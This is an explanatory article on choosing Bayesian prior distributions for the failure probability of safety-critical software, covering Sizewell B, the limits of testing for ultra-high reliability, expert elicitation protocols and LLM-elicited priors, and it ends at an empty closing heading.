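# Choosing Prior Probabilities for the Reliability of Software and Autonomous Systems

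## What does the prior contribute to a reliability claim?

The makers of a reactor protection system, a flight controller or a self-driving car usually have to show that it fails very rarely before a regulator allows it into service. One way to show this is Bayesian inference. An assessor chooses a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each failure rate the system might have, then tests the system and uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the test results into a posterior distribution. The reliability claim is based on the posterior, so it depends on the assessor's earlier beliefs as well as the test results. The prior makes little difference when the test record is long and contains many failures. Safety-critical systems rarely have such a record, because they should almost never fail and developers normally fix the fault and restart testing when they do.

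### Failure as a matter of chance

Reliability engineers use the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for equipment that acts only when called on. The pfd is the unknown chance that the system fails on a single demand under its real conditions of use. A much-discussed example is the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software must shut the reactor down when sensor readings show a dangerous condition, and each such episode counts as one demand. Equipment that runs all the time, such as a flight controller, has a failure rate per hour instead, and assessors of road vehicles often use a rate per mile.

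Software has a failure probability because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order, and some of those inputs may trigger a fault. The program itself does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that in one sense it is simply correct or incorrect. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, separate two kinds of uncertainty. A program that has failed in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances they are or when they will arise. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) measures this uncertainty in the world, which is called aleatory. The assessor is also uncertain about the value of the pfd. This second uncertainty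 is epistemic, and the prior and posterior distributions describe it. An assessor who learned that the pfd was exactly 0.001 would have no epistemic uncertainty left about it, but still could not tell whether the next demand would fail.

To learn about the pfd, testers need cases that resemble real use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing, also called operational testing, as testing in which a random process generates cases with the probabilities they would have in actual use. A tester who picks unusually difficult cases by hand may find more bugs, but the share of those cases that fail is not an estimate of the pfd.

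The simplest model treats successive demands as independent trials with the same pfd, like tosses of a heavily biased coin. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, list the conditions that IEC 61508, the international standard on functional safety, attaches to this kind of test. They include tests that follow the distribution of real demands, runs that are independent of each other, and testers who can detect any failure. A reactor protection system comes close to meeting these conditions. It normally resets after each shutdown, so the software starts from the same state, and a tester can easily recognise the right response to a simulated accident, which is to trip the reactor.

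Most software fits the model less well. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the record, not merely a similar one. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into maintenance mode, and it stops doing its job. That combination never occurs in the operating history but occasionally occurs in the new application. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the model in most cases. A program whose 16-bit counter wraps round to zero can succeed 65,535 times in a row and then fail with certainty. One that mishandles 29 February could have run without failure for some 35,000 hours from March 2016 and then failed on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a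 Bernoulli Process*, replied that such examples violate the conditions for using the model. This answers the mathematical objection, but a practical one remains, because an assessor looking only at a clean record cannot tell whether the conditions hold.

The standard Bayesian calculation assumes that test outcomes are independent, and doubt about that assumption can greatly affect confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered an assessor who gives a 5% probability to successes and failures coming in clusters. In the least favourable case, the assessor's confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero, because a long run of successes begins to look like clustering.

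### From prior to posterior

Write p for the pfd and f(p) for the prior density. Suppose the system fails on k out of n demands. The likelihood, meaning the probability of that record for a given p, is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it adds up to one:

f(p | k, n) = p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) f(p) / ∫ q^k (1 − q)^(n − k) f(q) dq

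where the integral runs over all values q from 0 to 1.

A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01 has about a 0.00004 chance of completing 1,000 demands without failure. The chance is 0.37 for a pfd of 0.001, 0.90 for 0.0001 and 0.99 for 0.00001. Observing 1,000 demands without failure therefore almost rules out a pfd of 0.01, but it barely helps distinguish 0.0001 from 0.00001, because the result is nearly as likely under one as under the other. If the assessor then concludes that 0.00001 is much more likely than 0.0001, that conclusion comes from the prior.

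Assessors often use a Beta prior, which has density proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1) for two positive numbers a and b, and mean a/(a + b). It is convenient because the posterior after k failures in n demands is also a Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Updating therefore only requires adding the observed failures to a and the successes to b. Loosely, a and b are the numbers of failures and successes the assessor has counted before testing starts. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely, though this does not necessarily represent ignorance.

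### Three different results from one posterior

An assessor can draw at least three numbers from the posterior, and people confuse them easily.

The expected pfd is the posterior mean, which for a Beta prior equals (a + k)/(a + b + n). It is also the probability that the system will fail on the next randomly chosen demand, accounting for both kinds of uncertainty. Bishop and colleagues describe it as the figure an expert might use in the safety case for a wider plant. Posterior confidence is the posterior probability that the pfd lies below a stated bound, such as 0.001. A third measure is the probability that the system survives m further demands without failing, which is the average of (1 − p)^m over the posterior.

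With a uniform prior and no failures in n demands, all three have simple formulas. Posterior confidence in a bound of 0.001 is 1 − 0.999^(n + 1). For this to reach 99%, n + 1 must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.999), or about 4,602.9, so the smallest sufficient n is 4,602. Littlewood and Wright (1997) worked through this example in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, with the testing of a reactor protection system in mind, and the figure recurs across the field. The testers at Sizewell B rounded up and ran the software through 5,000 simulated demands.

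| Result, with a uniform prior and no failures | Formula | After 4,602 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pfd | 1/(n + 2) | 0.00022 |
| Posterior confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 | 1 − 0.999^(n + 1) | 99% |
| Probability of surviving m further demands | (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) | 99% for m = 46, 82% for m = 1,000 |

So the same evidence supports both "99% confident that the pfd is below 0.001" and "an 18% chance of at least one failure in the next thousand demands". Littlewood and Wright think a regulator needs the second kind of statement, and they warn against treating 0.001 as the true pfd merely because 99% sounds like near-certainty. Having 99% confidence in the bound doesn't determine how the remaining 1% of probability is spread above it. The expected pfd is at most about 0.001 if that 1% lies just above the bound, but at least ten times higher if it lies close to a pfd of 1, where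 the system nearly always fails.

The two targets also require different amounts of further testing after a failure. Suppose the first test ends in a failure and the developers repair the fault. Littlewood and Wright calculate that the system then needs 6,635 demands in total, with only that one failure among them, to regain 99% confidence in the bound, and 9,229 to regain a 99% chance of surviving 46 further demands. If the failure came on the last demand of the original test, the developers need 2,033 more failure-free demands for the confidence target, which is fewer than the first test required, and 4,627 more for the survival target. Both calculations assume that the repair leaves the pfd unchanged. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a repair that introduces a new fault could increase the pfd by any amount.

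A prior that is cautious for one of these results may not be cautious for another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find that the least favourable prior for survival of m further demands differs from the least favourable prior for confidence in a bound. An assessor therefore has to decide what to claim before judging whether a prior is cautious.

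### Posterior and classical confidence

Classical, or frequentist, statistics uses no prior and requires almost the same number of tests, 4,603 demands without a failure, for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. But this confidence has a different meaning. If the pfd were 0.001 or worse, a system would have at most a 1% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. That 1% is a property of the test, not the probability that this particular system, having passed, has a pfd of 0.001 or worse.

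Classical confidence in a reliability claim can differ greatly from the claim's probability under Bayes' rule, as an invented case shows. Suppose one in a thousand of a supplier's systems has a pfd of 0.0001 and all the others have a pfd of 0.0011. A system picked at random passes 4,603 demands without failure. Classical confidence that its pfd is below 0.001 is 99%, as before. But there are so many bad systems that some of them would also pass, and by Bayes' rule the probability that this is one of the good ones is only about 9%.

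Bishop and Povyakalo derive the classical bound on the pfd after n failure-free tests. With confidence 1 − α, the pfd is no more than 1 − α^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/α)/n, which is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 3/n at 95%. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate how much testing is needed to support a failure probability of 1 in N, which is about 4.6 × N failure-free demands or hours at 99% confidence and 3 × N at 95%.

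Littlewood and Wright prove that, for a bound on the pfd, the uniform prior always requires exactly one demand fewer than the classical method, however many failures the record contains. The two methods would not agree this closely with a different prior. This near-agreement probably helps explain why so many engineers read a classical confidence level as the probability that the claim is true.

### Why the prior matters most when failures are rare

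Salako and Zhao give three Beta priors that different assessors might hold. All have an expected pfd of 0.0001, but they differ in shape. The prior with a = 0.1 puts most of its probability on extremely small values and has a thin tail of larger ones. The updating rule gives the following results for two imaginary records of 100,000 demands, one with no failures and one with 100.

| Prior | Confidence that pfd < 0.0001 before testing | Expected pfd after no failures | Confidence that pfd < 0.000001 after no failures | Expected pfd after 100 failures |
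|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20000) | 60% | 0.000017 | 0.7% | 0.00085 |
| Beta(1, 10000) | 63% | 0.0000091 | 10% | 0.00092 |
| Beta(0.1, 1000) | 83% | 0.00000099 | 83% | 0.00099 |

The assessors' expected pfds differ by a factor of 17 when no failures have been observed. With 100 failures, they are all close to the observed frequency of one in a thousand, and the largest is 17% higher than the smallest.

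The formula for the posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), shows why. After 100 failures the numerators are 102, 101 and 100.1, so the prior barely affects them. After no failures the numerator is a itself, which the assessor chose before testing. Longer testing without failures drives all three posterior means towards zero, but the ratio of the highest to the lowest rises towards 20, the ratio of their values of a.

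The clean record is still useful. After 100,000 demands without failure, all three assessors are more than 99.9% confident that the pfd is below 0.0001, because the test was long enough to expose a much worse system. But 100,000 demands are too few to provide much evidence that the pfd is below 0.000001, so the assessors' confidence in that claim ranges from under 1% to 83%, even though they all have the same test record.

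### Ultra-high reliability

Some systems require a failure rate far lower than any test can demonstrate. The best-known requirement, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 hours of flight. This is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They asked whether anyone could know in advance that software met the requirement.

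They took the most favourable evidence that testing can supply, a period t0 without a single failure, and assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The chance of surviving a further t hours, for a known λ, is then e^(−λt). For λ they used a Gamma prior, the continuous-time counterpart of the Beta, with density proportional to λ^(a − 1) e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b, so one may think of a failures in b hours of earlier experience. A clean test of length t0 changes b to b + t0 and leaves a alone. Averaging e^(−λt) over the resulting posterior gives the probability of surviving t more hours:

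P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a

What if the assessor has no prior opinion to put into a and b? The obvious move is to let both shrink to zero so that the data can speak for themselves, but Littlewood and Strigini show that with no failures this leaves a posterior that does not add up to one and predicts nothing. They fell back on a flat density over all positive rates, one of several candidates for an "ignorance" prior. It corresponds to a = 1 with b at zero, and the formula becomes

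P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0/(t0 + t)

When t equals t0, the probability is exactly one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same formula, its chance of lasting a further million hours is about one in a thousand. To reach a median time to failure of 10^9 hours, the testers would have to observe 10^9 hours of operation without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

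Because a real assessor has prior opinions, Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a median time to failure of a million hours. The survival formula with t0 = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000 must equal one half, and many pairs of a and b satisfy that. One pair is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before the test, an assessor with this prior already gave the system a 0.458 chance of surviving a million hours. With a = 0.50 and b = 332,333, the chance was already 0.499. In both cases the assessor nearly believed the claim before the test, which raised the probability only to 0.5.

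The result does not depend on the Gamma distribution. For any prior, the probability of surviving 1,001,000 hours equals the probability of surviving the first 1,000 multiplied by the probability of then surviving a million more. The assessor with a = 0.11 expected the system to pass the 1,000-hour test with probability 0.92. To give it a probability of one half of surviving a million more hours after the test, that assessor must have started with a probability of 0.92 × 0.5, or 0.46, that it would survive all 1,001,000. Passing a test multiplies the probability of surviving the full period by the inverse of the probability of passing. Most developers expect to pass, so the increase is usually small.

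Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion that the assessor "must initially believe" the claim is a little too strong. An assessor who gave the system only an even chance of lasting 1,000 hours could start with a probability of 0.25 for the million hours and still reach one half after seeing it do so. A Gamma prior with a just above 0.1 and b equal to one hour has this effect. It describes someone who thinks the system is either very reliable or very unreliable, with little in between, so even a short test is informative. It would be odd to submit safety-critical software for approval while believing this.

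Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA in the same year, reached a similar conclusion with classical methods, which use no prior. They took a required failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours, and asked how long a life test would last. In a life test, engineers run a number of copies until a fixed number of them have failed. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test that stops at one failure and has a 5% risk of rejecting a good system also has a risk of more than 50% of accepting one that is ten times worse. Cutting that second risk to 1% means waiting for three failures, which would take 342 years on average with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini expected Bayesian and classical answers to agree to within a factor of ten or so unless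 the Bayesian starts with very strong beliefs, which they said would need their own scientific foundation.

None of this sets a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier article and complained that readers had credited them with hard limits they had never proposed, typically a pfd of 10^−4 or 10^−5. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for. Cheaper computers had since allowed testers to simulate far more demands and so demonstrate lower pfds. Requirements had also become stricter, as a proposed British reactor needed a protection system with a pfd no worse than 10^−9, against 10^−7 for Sizewell B twenty years earlier. When testers can simulate many demands, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the mechanism that judges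 each response can be trusted.

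## Why is a prior for software or an autonomous system so hard to state?

Before a safety-critical system enters service, an assessor usually knows a good deal about it besides its test results. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, imagine two programs that have passed the same number of tests, one written by the best developers on the market and the other by unskilled amateurs. Classical statistics gives both programs the same confidence bound because it uses only the test results. In a Bayesian assessment, the prior reflects the difference between the developers, so the assessor has to turn knowledge about people, methods and designs into probabilities.

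Two made-up priors in the same article illustrate how much can depend on this step. The requirement is a pfd no greater than 0.0001. For a product of a mediocre process, the assessor expects a pfd of 0.00009 and puts the risk of missing the requirement at 21%. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the expected pfd falls to 0.00003 and the risk to 5%. For a product of a better process, the assessor starts with an expected pfd of 0.00003 and a risk of 5%, which the same test results reduce to 0.00002 and 1%. Believing in the better process therefore has about the same effect on the assessor's confidence as 10,000 tests without a failure, even if the belief is mistaken.

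### What assessors know before operation

Much of this knowledge concerns the development process. Standards for critical software list the techniques developers should use for each level of required reliability. IEC 61508, for example, defines safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 2 function that acts on demand should have a pfd between 0.001 and 0.01. But Bishop and colleagues point out that the standard gives no guidance on how much evidence would justify a particular confidence that a system belongs to its level. Strigini and Fenton accept that the listed techniques may be useful or even necessary, but don't think they guarantee any level of reliability. In 1996, they knew of no evidence that developers with a higher rating on the Capability Maturity Model, a scale for how disciplined an organisation's software process is, delivered more reliable products. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission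 (NRC), in *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018), still found little agreement about which features of development matter and by how much. The NRC attributed this mainly to the diversity of software and the secrecy of developers' data.

An assessor might instead look at how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini object that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask how similar, if at all, building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, define two products as similar if the assessor, before seeing either in operation, would not expect one to be more reliable than the other. Their true pfds may still differ widely. To learn how widely, the assessor needs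 records of many products, but usually has long records of only a few. Littlewood and Wright found that even failure-free records from earlier products raise confidence in a new one "only modestly".

The record of a development method has the same shortage. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced n systems, all of which reached the required reliability. They treat each project as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and start with no opinion about that chance. The probability that the next project also succeeds is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this leaves an 8% chance that the next system falls short, and reducing that chance to 1% takes 98 successes. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the earlier systems are known to have met their targets, which no feasible test can establish when the targets are very demanding.

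Even a formal proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input does not remove the need for statistics, because the proof may contain a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini note that an assessor who discovers such a mistake still knows nothing about the program's failure rate, which could be very high or very low. They expected better techniques to make these mistakes much rarer. They were less hopeful about a second problem, that the proof's formal description of the program and its surroundings may not match the real world. Bridge builders face the same mismatch and deal with it by designing for more stress than the bridge should ever meet. This works because a bridge that carries 100 tonnes will also carry 50. But a program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that is almost identical, so its designers usually cannot add a similar margin.

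Developers of autonomous vehicles can also draw on simulations and on safety monitors, which are separate programs that check the driving software's plans and step in when a plan looks dangerous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how hard it is to score such a monitor. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, engineers can see from what follows whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing bad happens, that does not prove braking was necessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model. They also have to decide which records to group together. In Salako and Muhammad's example, one category is dry daytime city driving at 10 to 15 metres per second with one version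 of the software, and the same driving in a different speed band falls into another. Narrowing the categories makes the records in each one more similar but also reduces their number.

Littlewood and Strigini think several kinds of good evidence should support a claim better than one, but they expect no dramatic gain when a long failure-free test follows a development process with a good record, because neither piece of evidence is strong enough. The assessor also has to judge how much the evidence overlaps. An experienced company probably also has a mature process and a thorough test programme, so counting each of these as separate evidence would overstate the support for the claim.

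### Sizewell B

In the early 1990s, nuclear experts assessing the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B had plenty of evidence of this kind and had to turn it into a number. The plant also has a simpler secondary system built in hardware, and either system can shut the reactor down. The original requirement for the primary system alone was a pfd no worse than 0.0001. The experts considered the quality of the production process, the tests and the static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Bishop and colleagues report that the experts could not agree that this evidence supported 0.0001 with enough confidence.

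The solution was to lower the reliability required of the software. A review of the plant's whole safety case found that it would still hold if the primary system had a pfd of 0.001, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, using qualitative evidence. The large operational test described in the previous section was done only after the reactor was licensed. It supported 0.001 with high confidence, but by the same calculation, supporting 0.0001 would have required about 46,000 failure-free demands.

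The test result was reassuring, but Bishop and colleagues could not tell from the licensing process how confident the assessor was in 0.001, how confident the regulator needed to be, or how far confidence in 0.0001 had fallen short. At one stage the argument seemed to be that the experts were reasonably confident of a pfd better than 0.0001, so they could safely claim 0.001 and treat it as the true value. Whether that tenfold margin is enough depends on how confident the experts were, and nobody had put a number on that. British law already expects operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and a British study group on safety-critical computers later discussed a companion principle as a remedy, that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

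### How elicitation works

Elicitation is a structured way of getting such numbers from experts. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, illustrates one procedure, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), with a July 2014 workshop for a British government project on future demand for health care. Five experts had to judge how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035.

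The facilitator first has to find a quantity that experts can judge. O'Hagan split the number of illnesses into the size of the age group, the current rate of illness and the percentage change in that rate by 2035. Good data existed for the first two, so the experts only had to judge the change. A pfd is hard to judge because nobody observes one directly. An expert may find it easier to say how many failures to expect in the next 10,000 demands.

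The experts then review a dossier of evidence, so that they don't rely only on what comes easily to mind, and practise on another question. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator tests this range by asking them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If they would believe the report rather than suspect a mistake, the range is too narrow. Next they give a median, which the true value is equally likely to lie above or below, and quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator avoids suggesting any numbers at this stage, because people tend to stay close to one they have just heard.

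The facilitator next fits a standard distribution to the answers. For a very small pfd, the choice of distribution can matter more than the answers. For example, if an expert gives a median pfd of 0.0001 and an upper quartile of 0.0002, a Beta distribution fits both numbers, and so does a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the pfd follows a bell curve.

| | Beta(1, 6931) | Lognormal |
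|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.00004 | 0.00005 |
| Median | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Upper quartile | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Expected pfd | 0.00014 | 0.00017 |
| Probability that the pfd exceeds 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Few experts could say whether their lower quartile for the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.00004 or 0.00005, yet a pfd above 0.001 is about 13 times as likely under the lognormal distribution as under the Beta.

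Facilitators try to catch mistakes by telling the experts what their answers imply. In O'Hagan's workshop, the fitted distribution ruled out any fall in the illness rate of more than 2%, and the experts decided that this was close enough to their view. For the pfd in the table, the facilitator could point out that the Beta distribution gives the system a 58% chance of completing 5,000 demands without failure. An expert who would be astonished to see a failure in that test does not hold this prior and should revise the answers. This is a good check on the middle of the distribution but a poor one on the tail, because the lognormal distribution gives a 56% chance of passing the same test and no expert's intuition can distinguish the two figures.

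A prior that simplifies the problem too much can also produce absurd results, such as making a system seem less reliable after it has run without failure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, consider a protection system with two channels that run different software. The system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. A full prior has to describe the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of each channel and of the system jointly, which is hard for an expert to state. In the simplified version, the assessor treats the channels' pfds as known exactly from long use, at 0.001 and 0.0005, and is uncertain only about how often the channels fail together. A uniform prior then puts the median pfd of the system at 0.00025. After 10,000 demands without a failure of either channel, the median rises to 0.00042.

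The arithmetic is correct. Channels with those pfds should have failed about ten times and five times. A record with no failures is most likely if the two channels nearly always fail together, because then fewer demands cause any failure, but even then the chance is only about 1 in 22,000. A sensible assessor would conclude that the channels are better than their supposed pfds, but the simplified prior rules that out.

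### Combining the views of several experts

Under SHELF, the experts see each other's answers after the private round and discuss their reasons. They then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to them. O'Hagan has never known a group to fail to agree on this, perhaps because nobody has to give up a personal opinion. But experts can also agree because they defer to a senior colleague or want to avoid an argument. In the 2014 workshop, the group settled on a probability of 0.2 that the illness rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one expert had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan says the experts had reasons, but the workshop's record omits them, and he concedes that a reader would be right to wonder about the figure.

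Two other leading protocols combine the answers by formula. Roger Cooke's protocol includes test questions whose answers the facilitator knows, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. Delphi protocols keep the experts anonymous and let them revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's views. The European Food Safety Authority recommends a version of Delphi that asks for probabilities, but its first attempt to use this version failed because the experts had not read or had not understood the emailed instructions.

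| Protocol | Discussion between experts | What each expert usually gives | How the answers become one distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Face to face, with a facilitator | Plausible range, median and quartiles | The group agrees on an impartial observer's view |
| Cooke | None | Median, 5th and 95th percentiles | A formula that favours experts who did well on the test questions |
| Probabilistic Delphi | Limited and anonymous, between rounds | Plausible range, median and quartiles | A formula, such as a simple average |

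O'Hagan does not think anyone can say which protocol is most accurate. A fair experiment would need many real experts, random assignment to protocols, and questions in the experts' own field whose answers later became known. The closest evidence comes from analyses by Cooke and co-workers, who found that weighting experts by performance beats weighting them equally. But they measured this only on the test questions, predicting some from the others, and not on the quantities the experts had met to judge.

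Cooke's method is also hard to apply to critical software, because the test questions should resemble the real one and nobody knows the true pfd of other highly reliable programs. An assessor could use ordinary software with long failure records instead, but an expert who is good at recognising a pfd of 0.01 may not be able to tell 0.0001 from 0.00001.

### How well do experts judge small probabilities?

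Many studies have asked people for intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. O'Hagan reports that in some of them as few as 65% of the intervals did, so the truth fell outside seven times as often as it should have. Some of this overconfidence may come from the questions, since researchers may prefer surprising facts. Experts may also feel pressure to give narrow intervals to look knowledgeable, although those who fear the consequences of a mistake may make theirs too wide.

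People also find it hard to tell one high level of confidence from another. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course to plan a taxi journey to Heathrow airport that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was a single small sample, but the result fits O'Hagan's view that people asked for a 95% or a 99% range simply give one that is very likely to contain the value. Evidence that supports a safety claim at 95% confidence may not be enough at 99%.

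O'Hagan therefore prefers to ask for quartiles. This is sensible if the middle of the distribution matters most, but a safety assessor is mainly interested in the tail, which then depends on the curve the facilitator fits to the quartiles. Asking about the tail directly relies on the judgements experts are worst at making. None of the three protocols avoids both problems.

The wording of a question can also shift the answers. In ten courses over four years, O'Hagan asked about 180 people how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that it had counted more than 2 million. Participants who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average to both. Similarly, when an expert is asked whether a system meets a pfd of 0.0001, that number may bias the answer. In a smaller exercise, participants gave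 an average probability of 0.077 to China winning fewer than 60 medals at the next summer Olympics. When O'Hagan split that category in two, the probabilities of the parts added up to 0.104. The same effect could well occur when experts spread their belief over a set of SILs.

Checking experts at the level that safety claims need would take a great deal of data. Suppose an expert gives upper bounds that should hold 99% of the time. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, about 300 of these bounds would all have to hold before anyone could be 95% confident that they fail less than 1% of the time. Each question would also need a known answer.

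### Experts on nuclear software

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 European experts to judge the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a safety function from a published nuclear case study. The experts gave their judgements four times, first after a short presentation, then twice as they received more information, and finally after a discussion. Three of them gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it reached SIL 2 or better, meaning a pfd below 0.01, yet their expected pfd was also about 0.01. This could happen if, for example, the pfd averaged 0.003 over the favourable 90% of their belief and about 0.07 over the other 10%, because that 10% would then contribute most of the expected value.

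Bloomfield and colleagues took this as support for modelling such beliefs with a lopsided distribution. They used a lognormal and made it gradually wider while keeping its most likely value at 0.003, near the middle of SIL 2. Once confidence in SIL 2 drops below about 67%, the expected pfd moves into the worse SIL 1 band. This gives some support to safety assessors, who often treat a system as one level worse than the evidence suggests. Nobody knew the system's true pfd, so the experiment could not show whether the nine experts or the three doubters were right.

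A Bayesian network breaks a large judgement like this into smaller ones. It is a diagram of linked variables, with a table for each variable that gives the probability of its values under every combination of values of the variables that influence it. In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) built one with an expert for the early stages of a nuclear safety system. The assessor enters what an outsider can observe, such as the designers' reputation, signs of commercial pressure and the apparent thoroughness of the manufacturer's checks. The network then calculates probabilities for what nobody can observe directly, ending with the adequacy of the computer system's specification on a scale from "awful" to "wonderful".

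The tables become too large to fill in directly. A variable with three possible values that depends on four others, each also with three values, needs 81 distributions. Littlewood and colleagues therefore asked the expert which influences mattered most and which combinations were better than others. They filled in the table from these rankings, treating the less important influences as small adjustments, and worked on ways to let the expert see the consequences and correct them. They described the result as a "first, unvalidated version", and it was still far from giving a pfd.

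The NRC's 2018 network does produce a probability of failure on demand (pfd). It estimates how many defects developers introduce and remove in each of five phases, from requirements to installation. One round of elicitation determined which variables to include, and in another, experts in nuclear control systems supplied the general probabilities. In a third round, people familiar with two trial systems, a control system for equipment at a test reactor in Idaho and a prototype Korean reactor protection system, described how those systems had been developed. The researchers also updated the experts' figures with published data where they could.

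The NRC assumed for simplicity that the probability of failure is proportional to the number of defects left in the software. This is probably the weakest step in its method. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with dozens of such faults can be far more reliable than a program with one fault that common inputs trigger. The NRC calls it "inappropriate" to use the results for regulatory decisions, because its researchers had limited data and incomplete knowledge of the two systems. Idaho National Laboratory's BAHAMAS tool takes a similar approach, tracing software failures back to human errors in development without relying on test data. It can produce an estimate before testing begins, but the assessor then has no test results to check it against.

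### Priors from language models

Researchers have also begun to ask large language models for priors, in the hope that the models learned something useful in training. They score the answers against quite different things. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) gave a model beliefs in ordinary language and checked whether the resulting distribution matched the words. For a belief that a coin favours heads, the model produced Beta(18, 2), which is a reasonable translation. This could save a facilitator some work, but the belief still has to come from somewhere else. In *LLM-BI* (2025), a model's priors led to almost the same posterior as hand-written ones, but the comparison used 100 data points, which were enough to outweigh the differences between the priors.

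*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test by asking models to draw on their own knowledge and measuring how far each suggested prior lay from the estimate that the data gave. The models often got the direction of an effect right, but their moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data. Claude and Gemini did better than ChatGPT in both experiments. Measuring the distance from the data's estimate would be little use for a system that has never failed, because the standard estimate of its pfd is exactly zero, however good or bad the system is.

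In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), language models gave 95% intervals for population statistics, much as people do in calibration studies. The intervals were scored on accuracy, how often they contained the true value, and how narrow they were. Larger models did better, while extra reasoning did not always help. The models were useful on familiar topics but did poorly on specialised health data, and web search made already accurate models worse. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a particular protection system is at least as specialised as those health questions, and no reference work lists it.

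A model might also give a plausible prior without knowing anything about the subject. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) checks for this in regression problems with little data by eliciting every prior twice, once with the real variable names and once with labels such as "feature 1". It also compares the results with priors centred on zero. If the anonymous version does just as well, the model's knowledge of the subject has added nothing. Safety assessors could similarly remove the supplier's name and the list of standards from a system's description and see whether the prior changes. This would show whether the prior depends on those details, but not whether it is right.

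### A judgement that others can inspect

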